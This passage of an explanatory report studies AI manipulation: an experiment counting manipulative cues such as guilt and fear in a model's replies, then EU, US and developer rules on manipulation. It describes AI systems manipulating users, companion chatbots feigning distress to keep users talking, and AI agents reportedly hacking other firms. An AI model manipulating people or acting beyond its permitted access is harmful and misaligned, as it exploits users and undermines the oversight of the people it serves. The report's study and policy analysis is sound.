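The AI changed far more minds than the cards did about investments, and somewhat more about policy. On health, the version without instructions to use cues changed no more minds than the cards did, and it made significantly fewer people more confident in their view. Participants rated the health chatbot as more repetitive and less helpful than the others. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested its system only on Americans discussing politics would therefore learn little about how it affects Indians choosing medicines.

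The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations because they had checked their AI judge only on that topic. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when they told it to use cues, and in 8.8% when they did not. Both figures are approximate, given the judge's performance on hard cases. The second figure matters more for ordinary products because it suggests that a model with a hidden goal can sometimes manipulate people without being told to. The most frequent cues were appeals to fear, maligning an out-group and appeals to guilt.

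More than tripling the rate of cues had no detectable effect on what people believed or did about policy. The 3-point difference in how many switched sides could easily be chance, and the other differences were smaller. People also barely noticed the change, rating the model's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 with instructions to use cues and 4.25 without, though they found it slightly less balanced with the instructions. On the other topics, the instructions sometimes had an effect. They raised the share of people who became surer about an investment and, on health, both the share who became surer and the share who switched sides.

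People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have used such appeals when someone was already resisting. The data cannot separate these explanations because the researchers did not assign individual cues at random. They also looked at many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that some arose by chance.

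Akbulut and colleagues conclude that there is no clear link between propensity and efficacy, and that evaluators should measure both. A system that constantly tries to make people feel guilty treats them badly even if it fails. However, their measure of efficacy counts everyone who moved in the intended direction, including people the model convinced with a sound argument, which is why they call it "persuasive efficacy". When the model had no instructions to use the eight manipulative cues, more than nine in ten of its replies contained none of them. If most people changed their minds because of the facts and arguments in those replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results would suggest, adding a few guilt trips could hardly have changed the total much.

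Measurement error may also partly explain the missing link between the cues and changed minds. If the judge often mislabels replies, a real link will look weaker than it is. The list of cues also leaves out flattery and the selective use of true facts, which may be more effective than guilt. Researchers could run a clearer test by taking a conversation in which the model argues honestly and openly, adding a single cue to a random half of the replies, and comparing the results. This would be easier to justify for false urgency about a kettle than for gaslighting.

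## How laws and developers' rules define manipulation

A regulator has to decide whether a company broke the law and can't answer "unknown", as an auditor sometimes can. Laws against manipulation therefore need a definition, although philosophers have not agreed on one. The best-known attempt, in the European Union's AI Act, covers much less than most philosophers would call manipulation.

### The AI Act's two bans

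Article 5 of the Act bans certain AI practices in the EU. Two of the bans, which took effect on 2 February 2025, concern manipulation. Point (a) covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques, and point (b) covers exploiting vulnerable people. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act leaves most of its key terms undefined, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets them.

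Point (a) applies only when four conditions are all met. Someone must supply or use an AI system, the system must use one of the listed techniques, the technique must materially distort people's behaviour, and the result must be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The first condition covers companies that build systems and companies that use them. It does not cover people who use AI privately, so a man who has a chatbot write a guilt-tripping message to his sister does not break the ban. A fraudster who has a model imitate a child in distress is not exempt, because the Commission does not count crime as private activity.

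Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice or words hidden under other sounds, work outside a person's awareness. The clause on these techniques combines covertness with the strictest reading of bypassed reasoning, on which the target does not deliberate at all. Read that way, it would cover very little, because such messages hardly work. But the European Commission also lists misdirection, or drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. On Noggle's account that is a trick, and a shopping assistant could do it in ordinary sentences.

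Deceptive techniques, the simplest form of trickery, present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A language model's ordinary mistakes may not count as deceptive if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. Labelling a chatbot as AI reduces the risk of deception, but a labelled chatbot can still break the ban. This is sensible, because such labels made little difference to persuasion in experiments.

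The Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities, which are similar to the weaknesses in Rudinow's definition. One example is background audio that makes users anxious. The ban can also cover pressure, because the Act's preamble extends it to influence that people notice but cannot control or resist.

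The European Commission interprets the word "purposefully" as covering manipulation that nobody intended. It includes systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data, citing Carroll and colleagues for this possibility, or from exploiting human feedback. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban does not require intent. There is an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation by a system whose provider took appropriate precautions. Two chatbots could therefore behave identically, and only the company that failed to take precautions would have broken the law. That is a reasonable way to decide whom to fine, though it would be strange as part of a definition of manipulation.

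The technique must also "appreciably" impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The first requirement resembles Hanna's view that manipulation worsens deliberation, and the second resembles Goodin's idea that manipulation goes against what the target would otherwise have decided. Authorities only have to prove that the technique is likely to have this effect or capable of it, not that anyone changed their mind. They usually consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets, but they can consider a particular person if the system tailors its messages. The Commission borrows much of this from consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. A medical chatbot that quoted only the survival rate might therefore meet this condition, though it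 would still have to cause significant harm.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the victim need not be the person the system manipulated. This condition only partly matches the idea that manipulation is self-serving, because it requires harm to someone but doesn't require anyone to benefit. In one example, a well-being chatbot encourages vulnerable users to exercise too much without rest or water, and some can be expected to suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem. Its provider may have wanted only to make people healthier. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant harm, though authorities also consider how many people the system harms, how vulnerable they are and whether they will recover.

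Point (b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The same conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm apply, but the system does not have to use a hidden or deceptive technique. No one has to show that it impaired the target's ability to make an informed decision either, because the Commission assumes that such people are already less able to protect themselves. Point (b) is therefore better suited to open pressure. The Commission's examples include a toy that praises a child for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and software that targets people in poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory loans.

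Temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation, but the Commission says loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. An app that exploited adults' loneliness would have to fall under point (a) instead.

### The Commission's line between persuasion and manipulation

Point (a) does not apply to what the European Commission calls lawful persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the aim, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate it. Lawful persuasion can include appeals to emotion. Manipulation, according to the Commission, mostly uses covert techniques and often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense. The legal researcher Théo Antunes defines persuasion more narrowly, as an attempt to convince by logical reasoning. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* reports that he distinguishes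 five forms of influence by AI, of which only persuasion has positive connotations. An honest warning that frightened a smoker would fit the Commission's description of persuasion more easily than his.

The Commission illustrates the line between persuasion and manipulation with two systems that detect emotions. The first, which it counts as persuasion, does so with customers' knowledge to give them better support. The other secretly detects when people are most likely to buy and then offers them more expensive products, which the Commission counts as manipulation. The second system both hides what it is doing and works against the customer, so the comparison does not show which difference matters.

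The Commission says an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely consent. The technique is the same as in a forbidden case, so openness and consent make the difference. Defenders of the hidden influence view would agree, but Klenk might not, because an app could disclose a technique that it uses only because it works.

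The Commission also sets a demanding standard by describing persuasion as "aligning interests and benefits for both parties". A campaign chatbot could argue honestly for a tram line that would put the listener's parking company out of business, and this would surely still be persuasion. In practice this may matter little, because influence that falls short of the Commission's ideal is still legal under Article 5 unless it meets all the conditions of a ban.

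The importance of harm is clearest in the European Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to make people quit smoking. The Commission considers the chatbot legal under Article 5 because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It does not seem to deny that the chatbot manipulates people, since it lists it among manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. A woman who had carefully decided to keep smoking could still object that somebody had changed her mind without asking her. Most philosophers would find her objection reasonable, but Article 5 gives her no remedy.

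### Gaps in the bans

The bans deal poorly with open pressure. Point (a) can cover influence that people notice, but only if they cannot control or resist it, and the Commission describes the influence as "primarily covert". Rudinow's definition was too strict in the same way. An AI companion that says "I exist solely for you" when an adult tries to leave hides little and is quite easy to resist. If the plea delays her by 42 seconds, the average for such pleas in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the harm is clearly not significant.

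The harm might become significant if the same thing happened every night for a year. The Commission says that psychological harm may accumulate and may not be apparent at first, and that short-lived effects matter more if they are frequent. One of its examples of a potentially forbidden system is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicide among the possible results.

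This is difficult to prove. An authority must show a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. A provider is not responsible for outside factors that it could not reasonably foresee or control, such as events in a user's personal life that make her depressed. But people often turn to a companion app because something else has gone wrong. If a lonely man becomes lonelier after six months with an app, it may be impossible to tell how much the app contributed.

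The ban may not cover small effects on many people. The number of people affected counts towards the significance of the harm, but the European Commission says that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". A shift as small as the one that Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot produced could decide a close election, yet hardly any voter would have suffered significant harm. The ban could still apply if an authority treated the damage to democracy as a harm to a group, but the Commission's wording makes that argument harder.

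The threshold also excludes minor commercial tricks. If a shop takes money from a kettle manufacturer to have its assistant call a rival's quiet kettles noisy, each customer may lose €20. This is clearly manipulation, but it would probably not cause significant harm.

### The case for a narrow ban

The Commission replies that authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly, because violations of its bans interfere the most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. If the law banned all influence that bypasses reason, with a fine of 7% of turnover, companies might remove harmless jokes and encouragement from their chatbots. With a threshold of significant harm, regulators also don't have to settle most of the disagreements between philosophers.

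Other laws can cover less harmful cases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers from misleading and aggressive practices, does not require significant harm. A practice can break it just by being capable of changing an average consumer's decision about a purchase. The shop with the kettles might be breaking this law, and the ban on aggressive practices lets regulators act against some kinds of pressure. Data protection law may also apply. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy fined the companion app Replika under data protection law, and that companion platforms have settled five wrongful-death cases.

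This reply is strongest for shopping and weakest for politics, because consumer law protects people who deal with businesses, and a voter talking to a campaign's chatbot is not buying anything. The reply also depends on the other laws being up to date. The Directive dates from 2005, and on 11 November the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to replace it. The Commission says that legislators wrote the old rules before personalisation and digital subscriptions became common, and that the proposal responds to a mandate to tackle dark patterns. The Directive still applies until the European Parliament and national governments agree on a text.

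### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission originally proposed banning only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones. The EU has since amended Article 5 but left both bans on manipulation unchanged. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, adds bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and raised the number of forbidden practices from eight to ten. The new bans took effect on 2 December.

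National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to demand information, run evaluations and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover while a breach continues. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict access to general-purpose AI models and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

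The first prominent investigation concerns hacking, not manipulation. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the Act's enforcement. If that is right, nobody had seriously tested the ban on manipulation in the 20 months since it took effect, and we can only guess how courts will read phrases such as "purposefully manipulative".

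The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would address companion apps more directly. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that it would require AI companions that minors can use, including general chatbots, to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would apply even if the companion hid nothing, told no lies and never begged the child to stay. This would fill the gap for open pressure, at least for children, but it would also go beyond manipulation by covering companions that are merely good company. Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. The same difficulty makes slow harm hard to prove under the AI Act.

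### Manipulation as a risk to society

The EU approaches manipulation differently in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess four severe risks. Three are loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and help with weapons of mass destruction. The fourth is "harmful manipulation", which the code describes as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort what large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions believe or do.

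The code's definition of "harmful manipulation" covers the close election that Article 5 might miss, because it doesn't require any individual voter to suffer significant harm. But it lists persuasion as a method, so a model could in principle contribute to "harmful manipulation" with sound arguments. The code treats influence that people cannot reasonably detect as especially worrying, but it doesn't require the influence to be covert. This breadth would be alarming in a ban, but it is easier to accept here because the code asks developers to study and reduce a risk, and a model that can change millions of minds with good arguments could probably do so with bad ones.

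Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage reflective choice. In *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), he argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated by governments or companies. He is more cautious about making this a general legal right, because the definition could be too vague or too broad, and because most lies are legal. He recommends that lawmakers start by forbidding particular practices, on the ground that some manipulators are in effect thieves.

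The comparison with theft fits subscriptions that are tedious to cancel, because the company keeps taking money from customers who are trying to stop paying. It fits guilt trips less well, because a companion app that pleads with a user may take only the user's time. Sunstein's advice to start with particular practices still makes sense here, since lawmakers can ban companion apps from feigning distress without first agreeing on what else counts as manipulation.

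### American laws on companion chatbots

Several American states have adopted rules for companion chatbots. Mills mentions laws in California, New York and Connecticut. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue the operator themselves. New York's law also requires a procedure for suicidal users, and it requires operators to regularly remind adults as well as minors that the companion is not human.

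These two laws mainly address one kind of covertness, hiding the source of the influence, so they do little for users who know what they are talking to and still find it hard to leave. An early version of California's bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a companion chatbot more, but legislators dropped that part.

Washington State's House Bill 2225 (2026) comes closer to the problem that De Freitas and colleagues found. It lists manipulative engagement techniques that companion chatbots should not use with minors, such as simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation. An investigator could test for this by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times and checking its replies. But designers can look for techniques the list leaves out. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the most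 effective reply expressed no distress and only hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say.

### What developers' own documents forbid

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules that mention manipulation, but for different purposes. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes capabilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and its September 2025 version added harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold for this capability if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow.

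This threshold depends on efficacy, not propensity. A model could make users feel guilty in every conversation and remain well below it, even though Google DeepMind's own researchers included appeals to guilt among their eight manipulative cues. A model that never used any of those cues could still exceed it. The threshold is useful for deciding how carefully to guard a model, but not for deciding how the model should talk to people.

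The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell a model not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by selectively emphasising some viewpoints. This rule covers the misleading use of true statements, which many definitions of manipulation neglect. A separate rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, but allows persuasive political writing that does not exploit their characteristics. The ban on pursuing a model's own agenda does not clearly apply when a shop has its assistant favour a sponsor's kettle, because the agenda belongs to the shop. Other rules in the document, such as those on honesty, may cover this case.

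OpenAI's counterpart to Google DeepMind's framework is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025, saying it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec and its usage rules instead. Within six months, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list of severe risks.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct the company wants from its model Claude, comes closest to a philosophical definition. Under the constitution, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where this is accurate and relevant, much like Noggle's view that fear is acceptable when the facts warrant it. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. The constitution also includes the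 rule of thumb that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

The rule of thumb would not cover a nagging chatbot, because nagging is done openly. But the constitution also says that businesses cannot use Claude against its users' interests, for instance through false urgency, threats or the exploitation of their emotions. Applying these rules still takes judgment about which emotions are relevant and what a user's interests are, and the company that wrote the rules can change them.

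The table shows how each rule treats the features. "Not named" means the rule does not single out the feature, though it may cover some examples of it.

| Rule | Bypassed reasoning | Trickery | Covertness | Pressure | Self-serving aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, point (a) | Must impair informed decisions | Covered | Usual, but not required | Covered if people cannot resist it | Significant harm required, but no gain |
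| AI Act, point (b) | Not required | Not required | Not required | Covered if it exploits a listed vulnerability | Significant harm required, but no gain |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Must be capable of distorting a consumer's decision | Misleading practices | Not required | Aggressive practices | Significant harm not required |
| KIDS Act (proposal) | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Likely emotional dependency in minors |
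| EU code of practice | Distorted beliefs or behaviour | Deception | Makes the risk worse | Not named | Effects on large populations or high-stakes decisions |
| California and New York laws | Not named | Mistaking a companion for a person | Hidden AI source | Not named | Not named |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Not named | Feigned feelings | Not required | Distress or guilt when a minor tries to leave | Prolonging an emotional relationship |
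| Google DeepMind's framework | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Severe harm on a large scale |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Psychological manipulation | Concealed facts and selective emphasis | Indirect steering | Not named | An agenda of the model's own |
| Anthropic's constitution | Forbidden | Forbidden | A warning sign | Threats and false urgency forbidden | Businesses may not turn the model against users |
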